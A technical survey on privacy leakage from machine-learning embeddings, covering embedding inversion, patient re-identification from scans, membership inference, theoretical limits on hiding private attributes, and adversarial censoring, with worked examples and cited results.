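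Some attacks of this kind target hand-designed features, such as keypoint descriptors. Programs that match photographs often store these short numerical descriptions of small image patches. *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, whose method stores such descriptors in place of brain scans, notes that other researchers have rebuilt images from several types of them. The rebuilt images were of limited quality, especially when the attacker didn't know where in the image each patch belonged. Most of these tests used everyday photographs, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work on scans.

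Text can be easier to recover than a picture, because a short passage contains much less information. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, a 32-token passage takes at most about 500 bits to write down. An embedding of 768 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, has room for 24,576 bits. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues used a search of this kind to recover 92% of 32-token passages word for word.

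*Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (Hashimoto, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from an experiment on images. It describes a way for organisations to combine their models' predictions without sharing records or encoders. Each organisation adds a small layer that converts its own features to a common form, the consensus embedding. The organisations train these layers together on unlabelled images they all have, so that different models produce similar embeddings for the same image. To classify a new image, its owner sends the image's consensus embedding to the others, and each returns a prediction.

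The attacker in their test was one of the participants and had the shared images and the matching embeddings. It trained a decoder on these pairs, then used it to rebuild new images from their embeddings. The images were tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and each embedding had 256 numbers. The decoder did badly, with a typical error between 0.20 and 0.23 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and a structural similarity to the original below 0.17, where 1 is a perfect copy. The rebuilt images looked like noise when the encoders were trained from scratch, and none clearly showed what was in the original when the encoders were pretrained.

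An error of 0.20 to 0.23 is only slightly better than the error of about 0.25 from always guessing the average colour on CIFAR-10, which requires no attack. This is good evidence that a straightforward decoder fails on these embeddings, but weaker evidence that they are hard to invert, for three reasons.

The size of the embedding may be one reason the reconstruction failed. If each number takes four bytes, an embedding takes 1,024 bytes and the original image 3,072, so most images can't be recovered exactly. But 1,024 bytes can store a recognisable picture of this size, so the embedding's size alone doesn't explain the failure. In tests with PCA, Suetake and colleagues rebuilt most handwritten digits recognisably from 64 numbers, but digits are much simpler than photographs, and a linear encoder is easier to reverse than a nonlinear one.

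The decoder's training objective also affects what it reconstructs. Hashimoto and colleagues trained it to minimise squared error. If an embedding fits a white cat on a dark sofa and a dark cat on a white sofa equally well, the decoder minimises its expected error by producing the average of the two images, a grey blur. A decoder trained to produce realistic images would have to choose one. It would get many pixels wrong, but it would show a cat on a sofa.

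Finally, it is possible to learn what is in an image without reconstructing it. The reconstructed test images couldn't be identified by eye, yet with pretrained encoders the participants classified 93% to 96% of images correctly using the same embeddings. Classification is the system's purpose, so this isn't a leak, but it shows that a failed reconstruction is weak evidence of protection against attribute inference. Hashimoto and colleagues didn't test attribute inference and leave a fuller study of attacks to future work.

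### Matching scans of the same patient

Bajar and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker could match two brain scans of the same person. They used OASIS-2, which has 150 people scanned two to five times over several years, and MIRIAD, which has 69 people scanned up to nine times over as long as two years. For each scan, they searched all the other scans in the collection for the one with the most similar embedding, and counted how often it belonged to the same person. This attack requires no training. The table also gives the balanced accuracy for inferring sex.

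| Encoder | Numbers per scan | Same person found, OASIS-2 | Same person found, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 512 | 92% | 99% | 68% | 69% |
| DINO-ViT | 768 | 82% | 97% | 79% | 87% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 512 | 66% | 97% | 70% | 78% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 2,048 | 58% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| SAM-Med3D | 384 | 14% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Random guessing | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

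None of these encoders had learned to recognise patients. AnatCL comes closest, because its training gives similar embeddings to people with similar brain anatomy. The three anatomical descriptors that guide this training alone matched patients nearly as well as the full embedding did.

An encoder can be relatively safe against one harm and risky with another. SAM-Med3D's features were by far the hardest to match on OASIS-2, but they revealed sex better than those of three of the other four encoders. AnatCL's features were the easiest to match and revealed sex the least.

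Shortening the embeddings wouldn't necessarily prevent matching. Bajar and colleagues repeated the matching test with just 15 anatomical measurements per scan and found the right person 75% of the time on OASIS-2 and over 99% of the time on MIRIAD. Singling out one person among 150 takes only about 7 bits, which 15 reasonably stable measurements can easily provide.

These rates would probably be lower in a real attack. Every patient in the test had at least one other scan in the collection, while a real attacker often wouldn't know whether the person was there at all. The collections were also small, and even a network that is nearly perfect at comparing pairs of images can fail to find the right patient in a large one. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained specifically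 to tell whether two chest X-rays belong to the same person. It reached an AUROC of 0.994 on a dataset of 30,805 patients. If an attacker compared one X-ray with an image of each patient, about 185 wrong patients (0.006 × 30,804) would on average score higher than the right one, though some patients would still be matched correctly.

A hospital with repeat scans can estimate its own risk before releasing anything. Bajar and colleagues use a linkability score, which is based on the probability that two embeddings with a given similarity come from the same person. A pair with a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a pair with a probability of 0.5 or less counts as zero. The score is the average over all true same-person pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 1. On OASIS-2 it was 0.93 for AnatCL and 0.26 for SAM-Med3D. The result depends on the assumed proportion of same-person pairs, which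 a hospital should choose to suit the size of its release.

### Is it the patient or the picture?

Two embeddings can match because they come from the same patient or because the images themselves are nearly identical. Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, studied whether an attacker could find other images of the same patient. Bajar and colleagues report that this worked for photographs of the retina, cross-sectional retinal scans (OCT) and chest X-rays. In 2026, Justin Engelmann and colleagues replied that near-identical images explained the matches. Even a crude comparison of pixels may match two photographs of an eye taken within a minute of each other.

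Bajar and colleagues removed 185 MIRIAD scans taken immediately after another scan in the same session, which partly avoids the problem of near-duplicates. The OASIS-2 scans come from visits often more than a year apart, so near-duplicates can't easily explain the 92% match rate there. But neither test measures what happens when two clinics use different machines, the case a hospital would worry about most.

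In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) studied OCT scans from the same device and from different devices. Using features from frozen foundation models and a small classifier, they concluded that foundation models enable re-identification from OCT scans. Matching scans from different devices may still be harder, because part of the difference between two embeddings comes from the devices. But an attacker with scans of the same people from both devices could try to learn how to convert one device's embeddings into the other's, much as an analyst uses anchors to align features from different sites.

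AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* describes a commentary in which Rui Santos and colleagues accept that foundation models may retain biometric and demographic information but argue that several factors make re-identification less likely in practice. They still want safeguards in the models and rules on their use.

Embeddings can also link different kinds of records. Some medical models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and give an image and its report similar embeddings. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models*, warn that this similarity can be used to re-link images and reports that were deliberately separated. If a hospital releases X-rays without their reports, someone with access to a set of reports can embed both and look for the closest pairs. A matching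 report may then reveal medical history that the hospital had left out.

### Whose data trained the encoder?

An encoder can leak information about the data that trained it, as well as about the records it encodes. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) studies encoders trained on many related tasks at once. A task might be one person's photo library, or one topic in a collection of forum posts. The attacker wants to know whether a particular task was in the training data. It can run the encoder but can't see the weights, and it has no labelled examples of tasks that were or weren't included.

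The attacker takes a few records from the person or topic, sometimes only four, runs them through the encoder, and measures how closely related their embeddings are. For example, the attacker can calculate how much each number in the embeddings varies across the records, or the average inner product between pairs. Training tends to make embeddings from the same person or topic more closely related, so an unusually strong relationship suggests that the person or topic was included in training.

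The attack can succeed with new photographs of the same person instead of the training records, although Abascal and colleagues found that it works better with the originals. They demonstrated both versions on celebrity photographs and on posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers.

They explain the difference with a simplified model in which the "encoder" is just an average. There are T people with N records each, and each record has d numbers. Each person's records scatter around that person's own mean with variance w, and the personal means scatter around a common mean with variance v. The attacker multiplies the released average's deviation from the common mean by the deviation of its own sample, number by number, and adds up the products. On average, the total is

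- 0 if the person wasn't included,
- (d/T) · v if the person was included and the attacker has new records,
- (d/T) · (v + w/N) if the attacker has the training records.

With 256 people, 256 numbers per record, eight records per person and both variances equal to 1, the attacker's total averages 0 for a person who wasn't included, 1 for new records from someone who was, and 1.125 for the original records. New records therefore give the attacker almost as strong a signal as the originals. Many individual guesses would still be wrong, because the total for a person who wasn't included has a standard deviation of about 1.2 when the attacker has four records. The signal grows in proportion to d/T but the noise grows only with the square root of d/T, so having four times as many numbers per record doubles the ratio of signal to noise. Training on more people lowers that ratio.

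This risk mainly concerns sites that train an encoder together, as in split learning. A hospital that runs a public encoder trained elsewhere doesn't expose its patients in this way, because their records weren't used to train it. If the hospital's records were used in training, anyone who can run the encoder can try the attack, even if the hospital releases no embeddings.

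## Is there a limit that no encoder can escape?

The attacks in the previous section mostly targeted encoders that were not designed to hide anything. A better encoder would leak less, but researchers have proved limits on how much any encoder can reduce the leakage. For a single private attribute, a site can calculate the limit in advance from how closely the attribute is linked to the task label. For all attributes at once, the limit is stricter and harder to interpret.

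### Hiding one attribute completely

Suppose an encoder hides treatment S so well that the features Z have the same distribution among treated and untreated patients. The recipient predicts from Z alone, so it must predict the diagnosis for the same share q of patients in both groups. In the example of 1,000 patients, the true shares are 80% among treated patients and 20% among untreated ones.

If 80% of a group have the diagnosis and the recipient predicts it for a share q, at least |0.8 − q| of the predictions in that group must be wrong. In the other group, at least |q − 0.2| must be wrong. Moving q closer to one group's true share moves it away from the other's, so the two error rates always add up to at least 0.6. In general,

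error among treated patients + error among untreated patients ≥ |β|,

where β is again the difference in how common the diagnosis is in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for automated decisions that have to treat two groups alike, such as men and women, but the mathematics is the same.

The two groups in the example are the same size, so the recipient's overall error rate in diagnosis is the average of the two groups' error rates. If an encoder completely hides treatment, that average can't be below 30%.

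An encoder can reach 70% if it can work out both the diagnosis and the treatment from the record. It sends one of three signals:

| Signal | Treated patients | Untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 100, all with the diagnosis | 100, all with the diagnosis |
| "No" | 100, all without it | 100, all without it |
| "Unclear" | 300, all with the diagnosis | 300, all without it |

Both groups get the three signals in the same proportions, so the recipient cannot infer treatment from the signal alone. The recipient is right for the 400 patients with a clear answer and guesses correctly for about half of the other 600.

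But an attacker who knows the diagnosis can do much better. Every patient who has the diagnosis and an "unclear" signal was treated, so the attacker identifies 300 treated patients with certainty. The conditional AUROC is 0.875.

No encoder design avoids this. Suppose the features looked the same for treated and untreated patients with the same diagnosis. The diagnosis is more common among treated patients, so features typical of it would be too, and they would still reveal treatment. The only exception is features that carry no information about the diagnosis. A site therefore has to choose which attacker to defend against. Sending only the diagnosis gives no new information to an attacker who already knows it, but lets any other attacker infer treatment with an AUROC of 0.8.

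When the private attribute is rare, high overall accuracy can conceal frequent errors among the people who have it. In the New Zealand X-ray collection, β is about 0.77 for collapsed lungs and chest tubes, and about 7% of images show a tube. An encoder could in principle hide the tube completely and still allow 94% accuracy, but nearly all the errors would fall on patients with tubes, and the recipient would misclassify 77% of those patients.

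### Hiding it partly

A site may be satisfied with making treatment harder to infer. Zhao and Gordon proved a version of the bound for this case too. Let δ be the attacker's advantage, which is the share of treated patients it correctly accuses minus the share of untreated patients it wrongly accuses, for the best possible attacker. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least |β| − δ. For the 1,000 patients, this gives:

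| Attacker's best accuracy on treatment | Recipient's highest possible accuracy on the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% |

The attacker in this table sees the features but not the true diagnosis. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the diagnosis reduces protection by one point. A site can achieve the results in the intermediate rows by choosing at random, for each patient, between the three-signal encoder and one that sends only the diagnosis.

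*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar trade-off specifically for privacy. Its bound is much looser in this example because it compares the groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the encoder completely hides treatment, the bound only shows that accuracy can't exceed 93%, when the true limit is 70%.

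Even the tighter bound can be a poor guide to how much hiding an attribute hurts prediction in practice. Zhao and Gordon tested it on Adult, the older set of census records, in which 31% of men and 11% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained a network to predict income and penalised it if a second network could infer gender from its features.

| Weight on hiding gender | Gap between men and women in how often the network predicted a high income | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Overall error rate |
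|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% | 20.1% |

With a weight of 5, the gap shrank by more than 80% while the overall error rate rose by less than one point. This doesn't contradict the theory. With a gap of 3.2 points, the group error rates must add up to at least 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5%, but they already added up to 27.5% before anyone tried to hide gender. The bound limits the total error, so a model that already makes many mistakes may not have to make many more. Raising the weight to 50 did real damage to accuracy and hardly reduced the gap further. (The gap describes the network's predictions, so a small gap doesn't prove that an attacker would fail to find gender in the features.)

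### The same limit in bits

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, express the limit as information. They assume that the record determines both Y and S. If Z is independent of S, the most information it can carry about the label is

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − |β| · H(S).

In the example, both entropies are 1 bit, so the maximum is 0.4 bits. The three-signal encoder achieves this because it reveals the diagnosis of 400 of the 1,000 patients and nothing about the diagnosis of the rest. If the features instead keep all the information about the diagnosis, they must leak at least I(S;Y), or 0.28 bits, about treatment.

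Zhao and colleagues also cover numerical labels and attributes, such as blood pressure and age. The correlation ρ then replaces β. If an encoder removes everything that would help predict S, at least ρ² of the variation in Y becomes unpredictable. With a correlation of 0.6, this is at least 36%.

### The privacy funnel

A site that shares features for general use may not know what the recipient will want to predict. It can then try to preserve as much of the record as possible while hiding the private attribute. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, defined this problem as

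minimise I(S;Z), subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R.

The features must carry at least R bits of information about the record X, and the site wants the encoder that meets this requirement while revealing the least about S. The "information bottleneck" in the title is roughly the opposite problem, in which an encoder keeps as little of X as possible while preserving information about one chosen variable.

Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, use a simple lower bound on the leak:

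I(S;Z) ≥ I(X;Z) − H(X|S).

H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the record that remains for someone who knows S. Features can carry at most that much information about the record without revealing anything about S, and each additional bit must reveal at least one bit about S. If each record in the example contains only the diagnosis and the treatment, H(X|S) is 0.72 bits. Sending the diagnosis gives 1 bit of information about the record and leaks 0.28 bits about treatment, the minimum possible. The three-signal encoder gives 0.72 bits and leaks nothing, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls perfect privacy. Both encoders therefore leak as little as possible for the amount of information they provide.

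This bound barely limits an encoder for X-rays. Knowing whether a patient has a chest tube removes at most one bit of uncertainty from an image that contains an enormous number of bits. The bound therefore allows an encoder to keep nearly the whole image without leaking anything about the tube, but such an encoder is hard to find.

Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a search that starts with a different output for every possible record and repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger reduces the leak most, as long as enough information about the record remains. Choosing the best merger at each step may not produce the best encoder overall. In October 2026, Bruno and Vaccaro proved that finding the smallest possible leak is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

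They also proved that approximating the answer to within about 1/n² is NP-hard, where n is the number of possible records. With 1,000 possible records, that is an error on the order of a millionth of a bit. A much rougher answer would be enough for a hospital, and the proof doesn't rule out an efficient way to get one.

### Hiding everything except the label

The limits so far apply to an attribute that someone has chosen in advance. Least privilege covers every attribute at once. Under Stadler and colleagues' definition, an encoder satisfies it with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

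P(guessing S correctly from Z and Y) / P(guessing S correctly from Y alone) ≤ 2^γ.

Both probabilities assume the best possible attacker. S can be any function of the record and the label, possibly randomized. When γ = 0, an attacker who already knows the label can't guess any S better by seeing the features.

The theorem requires every label to have a positive probability for every record (P(Y=y | X=x) > 0 for all x and y). This is realistic if doctors sometimes disagree about the same X-ray, or if the label is a matter of opinion, such as whether a face is attractive.

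Under this assumption, Stadler and colleagues proved that the leakage limit γ can't be smaller than the task's information gain. This gain can be measured as either the mutual information I(Y;Z) or the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the recipient's accuracy to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Suppose half of the patients have the diagnosis and the features let the recipient predict it with 90% accuracy. The gain is log₂(0.9/0.5) = log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. So there must be some attribute for which adding the features to the label multiplies the attacker's success by about 1.8 or more. If the diagnosis alone lets the attacker guess this attribute correctly 10% of the time, the features raise this to at least 18%. (Local differential privacy is no way around the limit, because any encoder that satisfies it also satisfies least privilege with the same parameter.)

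It may seem odd that the attacker gains so much after it has already been given the label, since the label is what the features are good at predicting. The proof has three steps:

1. Consider an attacker who doesn't know the label. One of the things it could guess from the features is the label itself, and the features multiply its success at this by 1.8. The worst attribute must therefore have a factor of at least 1.8.
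2. This worst-case factor is the sum inside the formula for maximal leakage, Σ_z max_x P(Z=z | X=x). If the attacker also knows the label, the formula is the same except that the maximum covers only records that are possible with that label.
3. Every label is possible for every record, so knowing the label doesn't rule out any record. The maximum covers the same records as before, and the factor is still at least 1.8.

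Learning the label makes some records much less likely, but the worst-case factor depends only on which records remain possible. A different attribute will usually reach this factor, because the attacker no longer needs to guess the label.

### An attribute that nobody would ask about

The proof guarantees that such an attribute exists, but the attribute may be very strange. Suppose 500 of 1,000 new patients have the diagnosis. Each patient's X-ray looks either suspicious or clear, and the features encode only that distinction. Of the 500 patients with the diagnosis, 450 have suspicious images and 50 have clear ones. For the other 500, the numbers are reversed. The recipient can therefore predict the diagnosis with 90% accuracy.

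An attacker who knows the diagnosis can already guess the look of the image correctly 90% of the time. The features raise this to 100%, a factor of only 1.11, so the look of the image is not the exposed attribute.

Now suppose the hospital puts the 500 diagnosed patients in ten rooms of 50. The 50 with clear images share one room, and the rest are assigned at random to the other nine. The hospital does the same in ten other rooms for patients without the diagnosis, with the 50 suspicious images in one room. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis has a 10% chance of guessing a patient's room. With the features, the attacker is always right about the 50 diagnosed patients with clear images, and right about one in nine of the other 450, which is another 50. That doubles the success rate to 100 out of 500, or 20%, though the attacker is still wrong about the other 400.

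The room assignment depends on the diagnosis as well as the image, and the theorem relies on allowing this. If S depended only on the image and on chance, the features could multiply the attacker's success by at most 1.11 in this example, because an attacker without them could assume that the image matches the diagnosis and do at least 90% as well. Many real private facts, including treatment, depend on both the diagnosis and the image, so the broad definition is defensible. But someone who worries only about what is visible in the X-ray faces less risk than the theorem implies.

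### When the record settles the label

If the label is a deterministic function of the record, perfect least privilege is possible. For example, if the task is to tell whether a blood-test result in the record exceeds a threshold, the site can compute the answer and send only that. An attacker who already knows the label then learns nothing new.

This doesn't work when the label is uncertain, because the site can send only its best prediction. If the true diagnosis differs, an attacker who knows both learns that the patient's record was unusual. Stadler and colleagues proved that, under their assumption, features can achieve perfect least privilege only if they are independent of the record and therefore useless.

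The change from possible to impossible is abrupt. In the room example, suppose the image and the diagnosis disagreed for only one patient in a million, and each room held one millionth of the patients with a given diagnosis. The features would raise the attacker's chance of guessing the room from one in a million to two in a million. The factor would still be 2 and the theorem would still apply, but no patient would have reason to worry. The least-privilege definition measures leaks as ratios, so it can make a tiny leak look as bad as a large one.

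### Counting fewer attributes

A definition that ignored contrived attributes might allow a better trade-off. Stadler and colleagues suggest counting only attributes that someone could compute efficiently, but they leave this to future work.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor showed that no useful release can protect people from attackers with arbitrary outside knowledge. In their example, an attacker knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone publishes average heights by nationality, the attacker learns Gross's height. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) responded to this result in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* by proposing to protect only attributes that are hard to guess.

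Saeidian and colleagues limit how much any single output can multiply the probability of a correct guess. If the limit is a factor of 8 and an attribute's most likely value has a probability of 10%, the attacker can never be more than 80% sure of the attribute. With this limit, the features can't reveal an attribute with certainty if its most likely value has a probability below 1/8, but they may fully reveal attributes that are easier to guess. Saeidian and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because easily guessed attributes tend to be facts about the population, such as the average of a large dataset, and revealing them is the purpose of the release.

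This argument works better for statistics about many people than for features of one patient. Half of the original 1,000 patients had treatment S, so anyone can guess a patient's treatment correctly half the time. Even a limit of 2 would let the features reveal the treatment completely. Many of the facts patients most want to hide are yes-or-no facts like this one.

### Twelve attributes of a face

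Stadler and colleagues also tested whether useful features expose ordinary attributes. They used LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs with labels such as "smiling", "oval face", "heavy makeup" and "male". They chose 12 labels that are at least partly subjective, so that the theorem's assumption would be plausible. They used each label in turn as the task and treated the others as private attributes.

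For each task, the researchers trained an image network and took the features from its last layer. One attacker relied on imputation alone, while the other also had the features and used a random forest. They repeated each experiment five times and compared the gain from the features with the network's own gain on its task.

For every task, at least one private attribute had a larger gain than the task. Features trained to detect a smile helped the attacker infer whether the person was white, and features trained to detect an oval face revealed a lot about gender. Stadler and colleagues got similar results with a larger network, with features from earlier layers, and when the attacker saw training gradients instead of features. They also tested a network for tabular data on 5.2 million Texas hospital records with 18 attributes, and again every task had at least one private attribute with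 a larger gain.

So the exposed attribute can be less contrived than a room number. But a gain larger than the task's own can still be small. If a network raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, its gain is log₂ 1.05, or 0.07 bits, and an attacker can exceed this with a small improvement. Picking the highest of 11 estimates also makes it more likely that the chosen one exceeds the threshold by chance.

Some information leaked through the label alone, and least privilege allows this kind of leak. In LFWA+, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31. A person who agrees to let a service rate their attractiveness may not expect the rating to reveal information about their gender.

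Finally, Stadler and colleagues retrained the face network for each task to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute then leaked less, but another leaked more, and the attacker's gain on at least one attribute still exceeded the gain on the task. On Adult, they used a different method to hide attributes while training a network to predict income. They tested four private attributes (age, education, race and sex), and the attacker's gain still exceeded the network's for two of them.

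## Can an encoder be trained to hide private attributes?

Zhao and Gordon trained their income-prediction network to make it hard to infer gender from its features with a second network. In this method, called censoring, developers attack the encoder during training and adjust it to make the attack fail. Censoring usually reduces leakage, but a new attacker can often still infer the attribute better than chance.

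### Training against a simulated attacker

Censoring trains an encoder and a task model against one or more simulated attackers, all of them neural networks. The task model predicts Y from Z, as the recipient would. One attacker might predict the private attribute S from Z, and another might rebuild X.

Liu and colleagues used both kinds of attacker in their Privacy Adversarial Network (2019), the system from the tea-bag example. The encoder and the task model learn to minimise a combined loss:

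L = λ_Y · L_Y − λ_X · L_X − λ_S · L_S.

L_Y is the task model's error, L_X is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt records, and L_S is the error in predicting the private attribute. Because of the minus signs, the encoder can lower L by increasing the attackers' errors. The weights λ determine how much each goal counts, and setting λ_X or λ_S to zero removes the corresponding attacker from the objective. There is no formula for choosing the weights. In tests on four datasets, the best value of λ_Y ranged from 0.2 to 0.7.

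The attackers have to keep learning too, so training alternates between the two sides. For each small batch of records, Liu and colleagues' procedure is:

1. Update the encoder and the task model to reduce L_Y.
2. Update the attribute attacker to reduce L_S, without changing the encoder.
3. Update the reconstruction attacker to reduce L_X, again without changing the encoder.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 twice.
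5. Update the encoder and the task model once to reduce L, without changing the attackers.

The repeats give the attackers time to adapt to the latest encoder. After training, the site keeps the encoder and discards the simulated attackers.

Training an encoder this way requires records labelled with both Y and S, and an encoder that can be retrained. A hospital that wants to hide the presence of chest tubes first has to identify which of its X-rays show one. To keep using a public foundation model unchanged, it has to transform the model's embeddings instead.

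### Gradient reversal

In 2015, Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced a simpler way to train both sides. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used it to hide facts about the people who wrote tweets. An extra layer between the encoder and the attacker passes features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient of the attacker's error by −λ on the way back. A single update can then train every network at once, because the attacker learns to predict S while the encoder receives the opposite of the correction that would help the attacker.

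Suppose making one feature smaller would reduce both the error in diagnosis and the attacker's error in inferring treatment. The gradients are 0.5 for the diagnosis and 0.3 for the attacker, so the encoder's combined gradient is 0.5 − 0.3λ. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.2, and the encoder still makes the feature smaller, but by less than it would without the attacker. With λ = 2, it is −0.1, so the encoder makes the feature larger and gives up some accuracy to hide the treatment.

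In both systems, the simulated attacker receives only Z. Hiding treatment from it completely can therefore reduce accuracy, and an attacker who knows the diagnosis may still infer it, as with the three-signal encoder. A site mainly worried about conditional leakage could give the simulated attacker Y as well.

### Hiding who is driving

Liu and colleagues also tested their network on photographs of drivers. The task was to recognise which of ten behaviours a photograph showed, and the private attribute was which of 26 drivers was in it. They used 18,000 images for training and 4,424 for testing, and picked 80 of the test images, showing 10 drivers, for a case study. They scored the features with newly trained task models and attackers.

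| What the recipient gets | Behaviour recognised | Driver identified |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary features | 96.1% | 65.6% |
| Censored features | 99.1% | 23.1% |

Censoring reduced the accuracy of driver identification by 42.5 percentage points compared with ordinary features, but the censored features still leak the driver's identity. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time with 26 drivers, or 10% if the attacker knew which ten drivers were in the case study.

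More surprisingly, the recipient recognised behaviour better from censored features than from the original images. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training picks up irrelevant details that happen to help on the training images. For example, a network trained to tell buses from sailboats may learn to detect roads, and then misclassify a sailboat on a trailer as a bus. Censoring discourages the encoder from keeping the background, so it may remove this noise.

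This is plausible when training data is limited. It is also compatible with the limits in the previous section, which require a loss of accuracy only if the private attribute is linked to the task label. If all drivers were equally likely to show each behaviour, an encoder could in principle hide the driver's identity without losing accuracy.

However, the case study is weak evidence that this happened. One image out of 80 is 1.25 percentage points, so the gain of 0.9 points over raw images is less than one image. None of the percentages in the table corresponds to a whole number of images out of 80, so they are probably averages over several models or runs. Averaging makes the scores more stable, but with only 80 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 99% is still more than one point.

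Another concern is that the task model was probably tested on drivers it had seen in training, perhaps in very similar photographs. Liu and colleagues describe only one split between training and test images, and the identification test needs the same drivers in both sets because an attacker can't name a driver it has never seen. They don't mention separating drivers between the sets for the behaviour task. New drivers would provide a better test of their explanation, because features that ignore identity should help most there.

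### What new attackers recover

Liu and colleagues report that the simulated attackers were about as strong as the new ones. Elazar and Goldberg found a clear gap between the two. They trained encoders on tweets for two simple tasks: predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and whether it had mentioned another user. The private attributes were the author's race, gender and age group. (The race labels were estimates based on location and wording, so race was unusually easy to infer from the text.)

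Each attribute had two values, equally common overall and among tweets with the same task label. Random guessing and imputation would therefore both be right 50% of the time, so any higher accuracy shows conditional leakage. During censoring, the simulated attackers' accuracy stayed close to 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new attacker on its features.

| Task | Private attribute | Task accuracy without and with censoring | New attacker's accuracy without and with censoring |
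|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 67.4%, 64.7% | 64.5%, 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 81.2%, 81.5% | 71.5%, 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 77.5%, 75.6% | 60.1%, 58.5% |
| Mention | Age group | 74.7%, 72.5% | 59.4%, 57.3% |

In the emoji task, censoring removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race, but only about a sixth for gender. Task accuracy fell in three of the four cases, so the improvement in the driver study isn't typical.

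The new attackers had no advantage over the simulated ones in size or data. In the emoji task, the simulated attacker ended at 49.0%, and a new one with the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the censoring, it reached 59.7%. A low score for the simulated attacker is therefore weak evidence that the features are safe. Elazar and Goldberg point out that an earlier study of private text features reported only the simulated attacker's score.

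The leak was worse when the attribute was linked to the task. In another test, 80% of the tweets with one kind of emoji came from one racial group, and 80% of those with the other kind came from the other group. The new attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without censoring and 60.6% with it. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested this attacker on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed just by working out which kind of emoji a tweet had.

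Censoring did better in a study of census data by Mandal, Amariucai and Wei (2024), in *Optimizing Privacy and Utility Tradeoffs for Group Interests Through Harmonization*. They consider two groups that each hold labels for the other's private attribute. Both send their raw records to a trusted third party, which trains the censoring networks and releases altered records. For one group, the private attribute was whether income was above $55,000 and the task was to predict whether more than 2,000 people were employed. (The records seem to describe areas, not individuals.)

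Mandal and colleagues trained four types of attacker from scratch on the altered records, including decision-tree models and a neural network. The best attacker's accuracy fell from 88% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and task accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. For the other group, the private attribute was whether more than 70% of the population was white. Attack accuracy fell from 98% to 59%, and task accuracy fell from 93% to 89%.

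Mandal and colleagues also gave the attacker 10,000 extra records in their original form, but this didn't help the attacker. A stronger attacker would have run those records through the censoring network and trained on the output. The third party lets the two groups submit records and get altered ones back, so a member of either group might be able to carry out this attack.

### Why the simulated attacker misses so much

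During training, the simulated attacker must keep adapting to an encoder that changes after every few updates, but a new attacker can study the finished encoder without a time limit.

The minus sign in the loss rewards the encoder for misleading the attacker as well as for removing the information it needs. Suppose an attacker infers treatment from whether one feature is positive. If the encoder flips the sign of that feature for every patient, the attacker is always wrong, but the feature contains as much information as before, and a new attacker can infer treatment by learning the opposite rule.

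The encoder even earns a larger reward for misleading the attacker than for leaving it uninformed. The usual error measure for yes-or-no attributes is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the attacker assigned to the correct answer. An uninformed attacker assigns 1/2, for an error of 1 bit. A misled attacker that assigns 0.001 has an error of about 10 bits. The encoder can therefore gain more by rearranging information than by removing it, until the attacker learns the new arrangement.

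Rare clues are another source of leakage. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten censored encoders and ten attackers, and looked for tweets where at least nine attackers correctly predicted the author's race. These tweets contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers were evenly split. An encoder has few chances to learn to hide a word that only one group uses, and uses rarely. People who use such words may be badly exposed even when the average attack score is low.

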